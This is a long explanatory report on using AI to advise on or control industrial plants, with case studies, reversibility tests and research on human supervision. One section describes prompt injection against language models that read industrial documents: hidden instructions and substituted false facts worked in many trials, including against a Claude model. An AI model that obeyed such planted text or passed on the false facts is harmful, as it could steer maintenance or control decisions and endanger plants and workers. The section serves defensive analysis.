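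The first trial of direct control ran from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The AI controlled the column for 35 days without a manual takeover, and all the product met its specifications. Operators working by hand would have made about 3,360 rounds of adjustments in that time. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," Sakura said. The company kept the plant's interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold, and its emergency shutdown system (Yokogawa, 2022). Rules limited the AI's commands, and operators could stop it and return to conventional control.

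The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023. According to Yokogawa (2023), the controller had by then worked in outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40 °C over the year, and the same model still worked after changes to the plant. Sakura reported in 2026 that the controller had been in routine use for more than four years without problems caused by the model. Yokogawa sponsored the article containing this report, and a long record in mostly ordinary conditions is little evidence of how the controller would perform in rare emergencies.

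The two companies report that the AI cut steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control. According to a footnote in their 2023 announcement, the comparison covers only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. If that were a quarter of all the steam the column used, the overall saving would be 10%. Yokogawa also claims that the AI improves safety because operators no longer enter settings by hand and so have fewer chances to make a mistake, but it gives no error rates before and after.

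The German company Evonik has applied advisory AI to a comparable process, separating 1-butene from a mixture of similar hydrocarbons. It reported in November 2026 that the system, which recommends settings but leaves the final decision to operators, had cut steam use per unit by about 6%. The company sees potential for long-term savings of 9% to 18%. Comparing 40% with 6% would exaggerate the benefit of letting AI act, because the percentages have different baselines and the plants had different room for improvement. An owner would learn more by alternating one plant weekly between AI advice and direct AI control, much as Luo and colleagues alternated their controllers.

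### What made these cases favourable

The building trials and the Japanese column had several advantages that many industrial tasks lack.

| | Trials with Trane | ENEOS Materials |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | A new decision every 5 minutes | Operators had adjusted the valves about every 15 minutes |
| What the AI changes | 12 settings | The two valves that operators used to adjust |
| Measure of success | Energy use, within comfort and equipment limits | Steam use, liquid level and product quality |
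| What takes over | Trane's rule-based controller | Operators using the conventional control system |

The slow pace gives other systems time to correct a bad command. Suppose a building needs 2,000 kW of cooling and its pipes hold 200 tonnes of chilled water. If the chillers stopped for a full five-minute interval, the water would warm by about 0.7 °C. If they stayed off, the building would become less comfortable, but its heat load would stay roughly the same. The reactor that loses all its cooling warms by about 4 °C in the first five minutes and 6 °C in the next five.

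When an AI is permitted only a few actions, engineers can examine the worst that each one could do. An AI that can only adjust two valves cannot disable an alarm. Clear measurements also help the owner spot a poor controller before it has wasted much money, because meters show within hours whether energy use has fallen. An instruction such as "keep the plant safe" has no such measure, because a plant can run for years without an accident while becoming more dangerous.

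The most important advantage may be that the owner loses little by switching the AI off. In the building trials, control alternated daily between the AI and Trane's controller, and a day on Trane's controller meant losing only the energy savings the AI would have made. The owner could therefore switch the AI off at the first sign of trouble without weighing a large loss against an uncertain danger. At ENEOS Materials, the loss from switching it off may grow over time, because operators who have not regularly adjusted the valves for four years may be less good at it.

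### Fast and hazardous processes

Critics object that none of this success carries over to the processes where a mistake would do the most damage. A controller that acts every five minutes would get only two or three readings between a complete loss of cooling in the reactor and the trip at 95 °C. Switching the AI off would not help once the reaction had run away. The cooling system learned to save energy through small experiments, which could be unacceptable where one bad result might injure someone.

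Some cooling engineers also distrust opaque controllers. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) describes purely black-box controllers as hard to deploy in critical infrastructure and recommends building known physics into the model. For example, the model should never predict that a larger heat load reduces the power needed for cooling. This rule prevents one kind of absurd recommendation, but it gives the model no guidance for emergencies that its training data did not cover.

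Supporters of bounded autonomy reply that a hazardous plant has many slow, narrow tasks that its owner can hand over to AI one at a time. Butadiene is dangerous, but an AI was able to manage the job of adjusting two valves to save steam. PLCs and trips already handle fast events, so the AI can work at a slower level, adjusting setpoints. When it makes a mistake, the existing shutdown system can respond just as it would to an operator's mistake.

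They can also point to a larger plant, Saudi Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, where Yokogawa (2025) announced in October 2025 that several AI agents using the same algorithm were directly controlling acid gas removal. This process strips carbon dioxide and highly poisonous hydrogen sulphide out of natural gas. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and kept the plant's existing safety functions. The company's initial results show 10% to 15% less use of steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases, and about 5% less use of electricity, but it described the evaluation as still under way.

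Research on data-centre cooling offers some support for keeping limits outside the learned model. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) cites work in which a controller first learned by imitation and a separate step then corrected its unsafe commands. This combination led to far fewer temperature violations than penalising the controller for them during training. However, overheated computers are less dangerous than a gas leak, and a correction step works only if it can recognise an unsafe command in time.

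There is less evidence from fast processes. *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) describes a partnership that Google DeepMind and Commonwealth Fusion Systems announced in October 2025. Its goals include developing real-time control of the extremely hot gas in fusion machines. The announcement sets out a plan and does not yet show that AI can control the gas reliably.

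The reply therefore justifies giving AI selected tasks in hazardous plants, but not control of the hazardous reactions themselves. Even for those tasks, the published results mostly measure savings. Yokogawa reports that operators at Fadhili intervene much less often, which could mean that the AI controls the process well or that people have stopped checking it closely. To tell which, an outside engineer would need to know how often the limits blocked a command, how often operators switched the AI off and why, and whether the plant's safety systems acted more or less often than before.

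## The case for autonomous operation

Under bounded autonomy, people take over when conditions become abnormal. Supporters of autonomous operation think this is the worst moment for a handover. An operator who has watched months of steady production must diagnose a fault while alarms sound, sometimes with too little time to think. Supporters want AI to handle disturbances, start-ups and equipment failures as well, with the safety trips still in place.

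If the cooling pump failed in the reactor example, the operator would hear the 88 °C alarm about eight minutes later. An AI or fixed logic that monitored the cooling water flow could start a spare pump within a minute, before the liquid had warmed by one degree. AI would add more than fixed logic where nobody has written a rule, for instance if the spare pump started but a half-closed valve restricted its water supply while a second fault made it risky to cut the feed. The case for autonomy therefore rests mainly on unfamiliar faults, because conventional automation can handle familiar ones.

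Supporters also see a safety benefit in avoiding unnecessary trips. Operators have to restart the plant after a trip, and start-up is one of their busiest times.

### Fewer and busier operators

Much of the workforce argument comes from Honeywell, a large US maker of control systems. At its 2026 user conference, offering manager Colin Hams said that about 40% of the industrial workforce would retire within a decade (Control Global, *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release*, 2026). If careers last 40 years and workers' ages are evenly spread, a quarter of the workforce retires each decade, so 40% would be 1.6 times the normal rate. The figure covers industrial workers in general, and control-room operators may be older or younger. When experienced operators leave, they take knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as which valve sticks in cold weather.

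Hams also said that performance varies by 10% to 25% between shifts because operators differ in experience. Suppose four crews produce 100, 95, 90 and 85 tonnes in the same number of hours. If AI helped every crew match the best one, output would rise by about 8%. But some of the variation may come from the shift itself, since night crews often can't ask engineers for help as day crews can.

People also have trouble keeping up when something goes wrong. According to Honeywell, an operator can supervise hundreds of variables in steady conditions but actively follow only three to five during a start-up or an upset. Manual interventions can rise at those times from a few an hour to hundreds, and at 300 an hour the operator would have 12 seconds for each on average.

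Honeywell, which sells technology for autonomous operation, links human factors to 40% of abnormal situations and unplanned shutdowns, and estimates that an unplanned outage costs more than $2 million. The 40% figure includes problems that people contributed to but not those they prevented, so it can't show whether plants would have fewer shutdowns without people.

Owners also want autonomy because it could let one operator look after more equipment. Suppose each production unit is in trouble 2% of the time, independently of the others. An operator with two units would face problems in both at once for about 3.5 hours a year. With four units, at least two would be in trouble at once for about 20 hours a year. This calculation underestimates the overlap, because a power cut or a storm could upset all four units together. A plant that gives each operator more units therefore needs something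 else to deal with some of the upsets, and an AI that only optimises normal production would not help.

Honeywell's chief executive, Vimal Kapur, said in November 2026 that hospitals, data centres and refineries run themselves "maybe 95%" and that people can no longer keep up with the exceptions. But he said the purpose of the new AI was to make people more productive, and he had predicted in April that Honeywell would build systems that were "more augmented and less autonomous" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Honeywell Technologies CEO says 50 years of automation have gotten too complex*).

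Plants can reduce the load on operators without giving AI any authority. The Romanian refiner Rompetrol Rafinare cut its alarm volume by more than 95% with Emerson's alarm-management software, according to Automation World's *Emerson Helps Romanian Refinery Cut DCS Alarm Volumes by More Than 95%* (2026). Where badly configured alarms overload operators, an owner could fix the alarms first and then see how much of the problem remains.

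### The trials at Ruwais

The most prominent attempt at autonomous operation in the process industry is at Borouge's plastics plant in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. Borouge and Honeywell announced a proof of concept on 25 June 2025 (*Honeywell and Borouge Launch AI-Powered Autonomous Petrochemical Operations in UAE*, 2025). They wanted to create the petrochemical industry's first AI-driven control room for full-scale, real-time operation (Bailey, *Borouge and Honeywell join forces to demonstrate AI-powered autonomous operations*). An AI had already been controlling a distillation column at ENEOS Materials since 2022, so the claim to be first depends on the plan to cover a whole control room.

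On 7 January 2026, Borouge announced that it had completed the proof of concept in a live production environment, after trials in 2025. The results indicated the "potential" to raise efficiency by up to 20%, cut downtime by 20% and lower operating costs by up to 15%, according to *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026). Borouge did not give the measurements behind these projections, name the production unit, or define efficiency. It did not say how long the trials lasted or what it compared them with.

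The downtime figure would have been especially hard to measure. If the trials began after the June announcement, they lasted about six months at most. If a unit normally has ten unplanned stops a year, it would average five in six months. A 20% improvement would reduce that to four, but even with no improvement the unit would have a 44% chance of four or fewer stops. The companies could have estimated the reduction in another way, for example by reviewing past stops and judging which ones the AI would have prevented. That would be a reasonable way to plan a larger trial, but the estimate would depend on their judgement.

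Borouge describes the project as a core part of an AI and digital technology programme that targeted $575 million in value in 2025. The programme had generated $573 million in 2024, from more than 200 initiatives, before Borouge announced the work with Honeywell, so the 2025 target is little evidence of the value of autonomous operation.

### What Experion Cognition decides

On 9 June 2026, Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition, a platform that makes recommendations and "automated decisions." Honeywell had already demonstrated the platform at Ruwais. Honeywell says it can act on the operator's behalf to resolve anomalies, let less experienced staff run a plant as a veteran would, and widen each operator's responsibilities.

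Honeywell's staff described the product in more detail at the user conference. It works roughly like this:

1. Before the system goes into use, a small language model reads the plant's written procedures and turns them into automated work instructions. Where no procedure exists, it prompts engineers to set out the steps.
2. The plant's own experts check the response to every situation before operators can use it.
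3. During operation, one agent looks for faulty sensors, another compares current readings with past data to find unusual patterns, and a third applies fixed rules.
4. When an agent recognises a situation, the system guides the operator through the response or carries out approved actions itself.

The sensor agent shows how much a small action can matter. Suppose the reactor's thermometer sticks at 80 °C while the liquid warms. The PLC would leave the cooling valve where it was, and no alarm would sound because 80 °C is a normal reading. The agent could notice that the reading had stopped fluctuating, estimate the temperature from the heat leaving in the cooling water, and give the PLC that estimate instead. This could prevent an accident. But if the estimate were 3 °C too low, the PLC would hold the liquid at 83 °C, where the reaction gives off about 23% more heat. The trip, which has its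 own thermometers, would still act at 95 °C.

The checks in step 2 make the product safer but also limit its autonomy. Hams said that the system does not generate responses "on the fly at runtime", because AI can be flawed and hallucinate problems. A plant that uses Experion Cognition is therefore automating answers its experts have prepared. That could help a novice on a night shift handle a fault that a retired colleague understood well. If a fault matches none of the prepared situations, the operator still has to work out what to do, and the argument for full autonomy is strongest for these faults.

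Descriptions of the operator's authority do not quite agree. Honeywell's June announcement describes AI agents "actively managing process abnormalities". Graeme Laycock, who directs user experience for Honeywell's process automation business, said that the system makes changes "OK'd by the user", who can pause it, review its proposed actions and refuse them. "In any case, the operator is still in control," he said in Control Global's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user’s elbow* (2026). But the system can also "autonomously execute approved actions when appropriate", according to Control Global's *Experion updates advance modular upgrades, AI operations and cybersecurity* (2026). The product keeps a human in the loop if an operator must approve each action, but it has bounded autonomy if an engineer can approve a type of action months in advance.

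In Honeywell's product, the control system has no access to the safety controller by default. The companies have not said which actions the AI took by itself in the Ruwais trials, or how often operators overruled it.

It is also unclear whether the product has shipped. Honeywell promised commercial availability in the third quarter of 2026, but by early December there was no public confirmation of a delivery. The version for Honeywell's current control system needs a software update, and the next control system is due in early 2027. In June, Borouge said only that it would further demonstrate the technology's potential and assess whether to extend it across Ruwais and its other sites.

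### Five to ten minutes' warning

Honeywell's most concrete result is that its software predicted alarm incidents an average of 5 to 10 minutes in advance. Honeywell (2026) first reported this figure in March 2026, when it launched Experion Operations Assistant, and repeated it when it introduced Experion Cognition. The pilot participants included Chevron and TotalEnergies. The assistant is advisory AI, and operators took the corrective action.

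In the reactor with failed cooling, a warning five minutes before the alarm would give the operator about nine minutes to act instead of four. An earlier warning gives a person a better chance of acting in time, so the pilots support advisory AI at least as much as autonomous operation.

The average also means little without a count of false warnings. If a program issued a warning every 15 minutes, whatever the plant was doing, its warnings would precede every alarm by an average of 7.5 minutes. Honeywell has not published how many warnings were false or how many incidents had no warning.

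The pilots' other results are similarly hard to judge. Honeywell says Chevron improved its response times. It also says TotalEnergies used alerts about steam disturbances to avoid trips of a delayed coker, which heats heavy oil residue until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke. At ADNOC Gas, trials in late 2025 showed "potential" for reducing unplanned downtime.

### Buildings and remote sites

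Honeywell has been more open about its work on buildings. In October 2026 it launched Forge Cognition, which puts AI agents on top of the systems that heat, cool, secure and power a building. It has manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, but Honeywell has not made the autonomous mode available. Its chief technology officer, Suresh Venkatarayalu, expects people to stay in the loop for perhaps two to three years, after which customers will decide when to switch to autonomous operation (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell*).

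Honeywell tested the platform at the headquarters of the chip company Nvidia, where it tracked about 900 pieces of equipment. According to Venkatarayalu, 90% to 95% of the alarms in the building's security and access system were false, and eight or nine people on each shift spent their time clearing them. Honeywell reports up to 90% fewer unnecessary alerts from the building management system. Operators can open each alarm the AI has classified and mark whether they agree, and these marks would be useful evidence if Honeywell published them. The company also identified possible energy savings of nearly 10% but had not yet achieved them.

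The reduction in alerts supports the claim that AI can relieve people of tedious work. It supports autonomy less strongly, because Honeywell has not said how many real alarms the AI dismissed. Honeywell's caution in an office building also counts against rapid adoption at petrochemical plants, where mistakes can do far more harm.

The staffing argument is much stronger at small, remote sites. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes about five employees, since a week has 168 hours and people need holidays and training. If each employee costs $150,000 a year, the post costs $750,000 a year. That adds about $86 to the cost of each megawatt-hour from a 1 MW power plant running at full output all year, but less than $1 for a 100 MW plant.

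Some developers of microreactors therefore propose running them with few or no staff on site. These nuclear reactors are small enough to build in a factory and transport to a remote mine or military base, and a remote centre could monitor several at once if the rules on nuclear operators allowed it. Their safety case rests largely on physics. In many designs, the chain reaction slows as the fuel gets hotter, and the heat that remains after a shutdown can escape without pumps. In the chemical reactor, by contrast, the reaction speeds up as it warms. If a microreactor works as its designers intend, the controller can respond to a fault it can't identify by shutting the reactor down and keeping it shut down until help arrives. This makes unattended operation more plausible than in a plant where someone must find the right response within minutes, and reduces the need for a sophisticated AI.

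### What an outsider would need to know

The published figures for Ruwais come from the company selling the technology and a customer that presents the project to its shareholders as a success. Borouge's production record can't be used to check these figures, because comparing 2026 with 2025 would mix the effects of the AI with those of damage to the site and an expansion. Debris from an air-defence interception damaged the Ruwais site on 5 April 2026 and halted some units. Borouge was also starting up new units that will raise its total capacity by 28%, according to Argus Media's *UAE's Borouge starts up Al Ruwais polymers project* (2026).

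To judge the project, an outside engineer would need:

- the unit, the dates of the trials, the definition of each measure and the results for a comparable period without the AI
- every warning the AI gave and what happened next, along with the incidents it missed
- every action it proposed or took, and whether an operator approved, changed or refused it
- the number of times the safety systems had to act, with and without the AI
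- the number of operators on each shift and the equipment each one covered
- separate results for faults that the plant's experts had prepared for and faults they had not

Plant records would contain few unfamiliar faults, because serious ones are rare, but a training simulator could supply more. Researchers could give the same faults to experienced operators, to novices with AI advice and to the AI alone, then compare how often each group kept the plant safe and running. Neither the *OperAItor* experiment nor Honeywell's published results include a comparison with trained operators. Without that comparison, the retirement of experienced staff shows that plants need help, but not that an AI acting alone would do better than their human replacements.

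## What counts as passive advice and a reversible action

The case for advisory AI is that an AI without access to the equipment is passive, so it can't disturb the process by itself, and that mistakes matter less when people can reverse them. CISA and its partners ask for more caution with active AI than with passive AI, and the May 2026 guidance on agents puts reversibility ahead of efficiency. Both ideas are useful, but a read-only AI can still change what happens in a plant, and cancelling a command doesn't always undo its effects.

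### Influence without a command path

An AI has a command path if its output can reach a valve, motor or breaker without a person passing it on. It has influence if changing its output would change how the plant runs. A read-only AI has no command path, but it has a great deal of influence if it determines which alarms operators see or when technicians inspect a pump.

The blackout of 14 August 2003 shows that serious failures can happen without a bad command. It left 50 million people without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. At 14:14, the conventional software that ran the alarms at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stalled. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* explains that the rest of the control system mostly kept collecting accurate readings and could still operate the grid remotely. But the operators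 didn't know the alarms had stopped and took the silence to mean that all was well. When a neighbouring utility phoned about a line that had briefly tripped, an operator dismissed the report.

Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines tripped after touching trees. The control room first told the IT staff about the missing alarms at 15:42, about 24 minutes before the cascading failures began. The regional grid coordinator had also lost an advisory tool, because an analyst had paused the automatic runs of a program that estimated the state of the grid and forgotten to restart them before going to lunch.

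Some products already control which alarms operators see. ABB's *Intelligent Alarm Management directs operators to critical events* describes software that finds patterns in past data and filters or masks alarms to suit current conditions. This can help when a large compressor shuts down and sets off many secondary alarms. But some alarms are part of a plant's protection. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* credits certain alarms and the operator's response to them with cutting risk by a factor of up to 10. If a tank gets too full once a year and operators respond to nine out of ten alarms in time, the automatic trip has to act once in ten years. If an AI hid that alarm, the trip would have to act every year.

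Ranking alarms is safer than suppressing them because the low-ranked ones stay on the screen. A regular test alarm would also help, since FirstEnergy's system had no way to warn operators that its alarms had failed.

Maintenance advice can also remove a protection. The fictional generator company lists only premature replacement as a risk, but if it trusts the model enough to cancel routine inspections, a fault that the model misses may go undetected.

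Postponed tree-cutting in Ohio contributed to the blackout. FirstEnergy inspected its lines from the air twice a year, and notes from 2001 and 2002 recorded many trees and much brush that needed clearing. The first of the three lines failed at only 44% of its rated load. An AI that had ranked tree-cutting last on a work list would have contributed to the blackout without controlling any grid equipment.

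### Code that an engineer installs

An AI that drafts controller code has a longer-lasting influence because, once an engineer installs the program, the PLC runs it every cycle, even after the owner stops using the AI.

In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran AI-written programs in a simulated plant. Programs from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the task in 84% of easy cases but only 24.5% of hard ones, in which independent jobs shared equipment. Of the cases where GPT-5.5's programs passed a basic check of their format and connections, 37% still failed or broke a safety rule. In one example, a program tells a gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper is slow, the lift rises without the part.

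Kim and colleagues also tried four methods that combined code-writing with automated verification, and found no consistent improvement. One program passed its checks but could never finish its task, because the code and the checks contained the same misreading of a sensor signal.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, found a similar gap across eight models. Of the programs they collected, 84.0% compiled (translated into a form a computer can run), but only 72.1% behaved correctly. They examined 157 faulty programs more closely and found that checking only the final output missed 98 of them, because those programs went wrong midway and then recovered. In a real plant, a valve that opened at the wrong moment could do damage before it closed again.

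In Kim and colleagues' main test, the models wrote each program in one attempt, without tools or revision. Chen and colleagues raised the share of correct programs from 74.6% to 83.3% by having models write several versions, repair those that would not compile and use automatic tests to choose one. Engineers also have more time to check code than most advice. They can read it and run it against a simulated plant for weeks before installing it, whereas an operator facing an alarm may have minutes. But both experiments suggest that a quick review would miss many faults.

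### False data and hidden instructions

An attacker can also influence a plant through an AI's advice. If someone falsifies the readings or records that a model relies on, even a good model will reach the wrong conclusion. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the model treats text inside a document as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that these models only predict what text comes next and have no built-in distinction between data and instructions. Programmers solved a similar problem in databases by separating data from instructions, but language models may never have such a complete remedy.

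Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, tested five models on industrial paperwork, including maintenance work orders based on sensor logs and technicians' notes. Instructions hidden in the source documents worked in 57% of trials. The most successful attacks across all trials replaced true facts with false ones, and these succeeded in 97% of the maintenance trials. The most robust model, a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, resisted nearly every other kind of attack but included the false facts in 45% of trials. Watson and colleagues suggest that a request to correct a fact looks like ordinary use.

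Three of the five models were small, a fourth was old, and the documents were synthetic, so the 97% is a poor guide to what would happen with a current model. The 45% is more worrying because it comes from the model that best resisted attacks.

A one-way link out of the plant does not prevent this, because the false document can arrive by email from a supplier and the bad advice can reach the plant through an engineer. Checking the advice helps only if the engineer uses a separate source. A work order based on a falsified record will agree with that record, but a technician who measures the pump's vibration may discover the error.

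Giving the AI a command path increases the exposure. Suppose an AI accepts 45% of the false facts an attacker plants, and engineers catch nine in ten of the resulting recommendations. Fewer than 5% of the attempts would affect the plant. If the AI acted alone, 45% would, unless a separate limit blocked the commands, and the attacker could trigger many actions before anyone noticed. David C warns that the potential damage becomes the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the AI's tools.

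The article therefore recommends conventional limits on what the system can do. It also passes on the rule that an AI processing material from an outsider should have no more authority than that outsider. For example, if a plant owner would not let a pump supplier change the reactor's setpoint, an AI reading the supplier's documents should not be allowed to change it either.

### Undoing a command and undoing its effect

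If an AI wrongly raises the reactor's setpoint from 80 °C to 84 °C, an operator can restore the setpoint in a second, but the liquid will take about four minutes to cool back down, even with the cooling valve wide open. If the extra heat has already spoiled the batch, cooling won't repair it. Similarly, an owner can stop an AI from switching a pump on and off every five minutes, but can't undo the wear from earlier starts.

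A practical test has to consider the effect as well as the command. An action is reversible if people or equipment can detect an error and correct it before it does lasting harm:

detection time + correction time < time to harm

Correction time includes working out what is wrong, deciding what to do, doing it and waiting for the process to return to normal. All times are for the worst case the owner considers realistic.

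Safety engineers already use a similar measure. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a definition from an association of industrial equipment users, describes the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. To estimate how much of this time remains after an alarm, Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, divide the remaining margin by the rate of change:

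time available = (dangerous value − alarm value) / rate of change

When the reactor's 88 °C alarm sounds after a total loss of cooling, the temperature is rising by about 1.3 °C a minute. The formula gives 5.4 minutes until the trip at 95 °C, but the true figure is about 4.2 minutes because the reaction speeds up as it warms, so Akintoye and Harrow check their estimates with a simulation.

They also cite a recommended minimum of 20 to 30 minutes for an operator to respond to a safety alarm. In their three chemical plant scenarios, the operator had much less time than that, so the plant could not count the operator's response as a layer of protection.

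### One action that passes and one that fails

The table shows the test applied to two wrong commands. The figures are invented, except for the heating and cooling times, which come from the reactor calculation.

| | AI raises the setpoint to 84 °C | AI stops the cooling water |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5 minutes, when a program compares the setpoint with the recipe | 8 minutes, when the 88 °C alarm sounds |
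| Finding and fixing the error | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Cooling back to 80 °C | 4 minutes | Not reached in time |
| Total | 14 minutes | More than 18 minutes |
| Time to lasting harm | 60 minutes, when the heat spoils the batch | 12 minutes, when the trip destroys the batch |
| Result | Passes | Fails |

If the trip also failed in the second case, the liquid would pass 97.5 °C after about 13.5 minutes, and restoring the cooling water would no longer stop the reaction.

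Better equipment could change the result. If a flow alarm sounded after 30 seconds and the operator restored the water four minutes later, the reactor would be back at 80 °C about eight minutes after the error, which passes with little margin. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) mentions a common rule of thumb that an automatic safety function should respond in less than half the process safety time. By that standard, the correction should take no more than six minutes. Fixed logic that restored the water within a minute would meet it easily. Whether an action is reversible therefore depends on both the action and the plant's sensors and backup equipment.

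Real reactors can leave even less time. In 2007, the reactor at T2 Laboratories burst about ten minutes after operators reported a cooling problem, according to the CSB (2009), the US agency that investigates chemical accidents. The explosion killed four employees.

The test also depends on knowing what could happen. In November 2024, a vent valve stuck closed on a reactor making caramel colouring in Louisville, Kentucky. The CSB's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026) reports that the sugar's decomposition accelerated until the cooling water could no longer control it. The pressure reached more than three times the reactor's limit, and the emergency relief system would have had to be four times larger to prevent the rupture. Staff kept troubleshooting when the site's procedures called for evacuation, and two of them died. The managers did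 not know the sugar could react this way, so they could not have calculated the time to harm. An owner who doesn't know that time should treat the action as irreversible.

### Waiting and shutting down

Doing nothing can also have irreversible effects. *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety* explains that safety analysts already count an operator's inaction as something that can start an accident. Investigators concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the 2003 blackout by disconnecting part of its system near Cleveland, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. That would have cut off some customers, but the utility could have reconnected them. Instead, the failures spread to eight states and Canada.

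Restarting a failed system is not always safe either. FirstEnergy's staff considered fully restarting the control system after they learned that the alarms had failed. They decided against it because the grid was in a precarious state and they would have had even fewer working tools until the restart finished.

Shutting down the example reactor makes it safe but loses a batch. In other plants, a shutdown creates a new danger. Suppose a city's water tanks hold enough for six hours. If an AI wrongly stops the pumps and staff restart them within an hour, customers notice nothing. After seven hours, the pipes lose pressure and contaminated groundwater can leak in, and restarting the pumps won't make the water safe to drink. In a hard frost, the pipes in a unit that has shut down may freeze and burst before anyone can restore the heat.

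"When in doubt, stop" is a poor general rule for AI in industrial plants. So is requiring a person to approve every action, since waiting may do more harm than acting. Engineers need to decide for each task what should happen if the AI fails or nobody answers its request for approval.

### Classifying tasks

An owner can assess each task by how the AI influences the plant and by whether people could correct an error in time.

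| Task | Influence on the plant | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| Giving extra warnings while existing alarms and inspections continue | Adds information, though false alarms can distract operators | Usually reversible |
| Recommending a feed rate | A person decides whether to enter it | Usually reversible in a slow process |
| Drafting work orders | Shapes what technicians do | Reversible if someone checks the facts independently before the work starts |
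| Postponing maintenance | Removes a chance to find a fault | Reversible only if another check comes soon enough |
| Suppressing safety alarms | Removes a warning | Often irreversible, because nobody may notice the silence |
| Drafting controller code | Governs the equipment once an engineer installs it | Reversible before installation; afterwards it depends on the process |
| Adjusting a setpoint within narrow limits | Acts directly, with a small effect | Usually reversible in a slow process |
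| Stopping a main pump | Acts directly, with a large effect | Reversible for hours at the waterworks, but only for minutes at the reactor |
| Changing a trip limit | Weakens the last automatic protection | Treat as irreversible, because the error may stay hidden until the trip has to act |

By this classification, a read-only program that hides safety alarms needs stricter control than an active one that moves a setpoint by half a degree. An owner can also make some tasks more reversible by inspecting the equipment more often. Suppose an AI wrongly postpones a two-day repair on a bearing that will fail in 30 days. A monthly inspection could find the fault too late, but a weekly one would leave three weeks to spare.

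## Whether human supervisors catch the AI's mistakes

People can reverse an AI's error only if somebody notices it in time. Under advisory AI, this job falls to the operator who checks each recommendation, and under bounded autonomy it often falls to the operator who takes over when the AI fails. Psychologists have studied both roles for more than 40 years, mostly with simpler automation, and have found that people often perform them badly.

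### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process can worsen problems with human operators instead of removing them. Designers automate because they regard operators as unreliable. But they can automate only the tasks they understand, so operators are left with the rest. Operators also get two new jobs, monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

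Taking over from an automated controller requires skill, which fades without use. An operator who has spent years watching a controller may handle the valves like a beginner. Operators also need an up-to-date understanding of the process, which they build by controlling it. Bainbridge warned that the first people to supervise an automated plant rely on skills from their years of manual work, and that their successors will lack that experience.

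Even motivated people can't pay close attention for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens. If a plant uses a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator can't check each decision by redoing it and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. In the reactor example, suppose deposits clog the cooling jacket until it can remove heat at only 60% of its original rate (k is 15 with the valve wide open, down from 25). The PLC opens the valve further, so the screen shows 80 °C throughout. But the temperature above which no valve setting can control the reaction has fallen from about 97.5 °C to about 88 °C, where the alarm is set. By the time the alarm sounds, only the trip could stop a runaway. An operator working the valve by hand would have noticed that holding 80 °C took more and more water.

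Bainbridge suggests that the most reliable automation may need the most operator training, because operators rarely have to take over. If an AI hands over control twice a year and five operators share the post, each faces a real handover about once every two and a half years.

### What happens when automation fails

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of this argument in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Volunteers did a navigation task with a computer adviser whose share of the control varied from none to all. When the adviser failed, people who had lost track of the situation took longer to decide. People kept better track when they had more of the control. The experiment was too short for anyone to lose old skills, so lack of practice can't be the only cause. Endsley and Kiris mainly blamed a shift from actively working things out to passively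 receiving information.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 such experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also left people less aware of the situation and worse at coping when the automation failed. The harm was greatest once the automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions.

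This finding is a problem for supporters of advisory AI, because recommending an action means selecting one. An AI that recommends cutting the feed by a tenth has chosen the response, even though it can't touch the valve, whereas one that only reports "the jacket has lost 40% of its cooling capacity" leaves that choice to the operator. The experiments therefore suggest a stricter kind of advisory AI that diagnoses faults and leaves the response to people, though this would also lose some of the benefit in routine operation.

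*Transparent systems, opaque results* describes experiments with a simulated aid for avoiding collisions at sea. It reports that how much people depend on an aid also varies with the aid's reliability, the difficulty of the problem and how well they can see what the aid is doing. Most earlier research on these influences used aids that only diagnose, so there is less evidence about aids that do more than diagnose, which are the most worrying given Onnasch and colleagues' result.

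### Experiments in control rooms

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, describe one of the closest tests of AI advice in a process plant. Their 92 participants, mostly drawn from master's students in chemical engineering, ran a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Each of four groups of 23 had a different set of aids:

- ordinary alarms and paper procedures
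- alarms with the non-critical ones filtered out
- filtered alarms and on-screen procedures
- filtered alarms, on-screen procedures and an AI adviser

Because the last two groups differ only in the AI, comparing them isolates what it adds.

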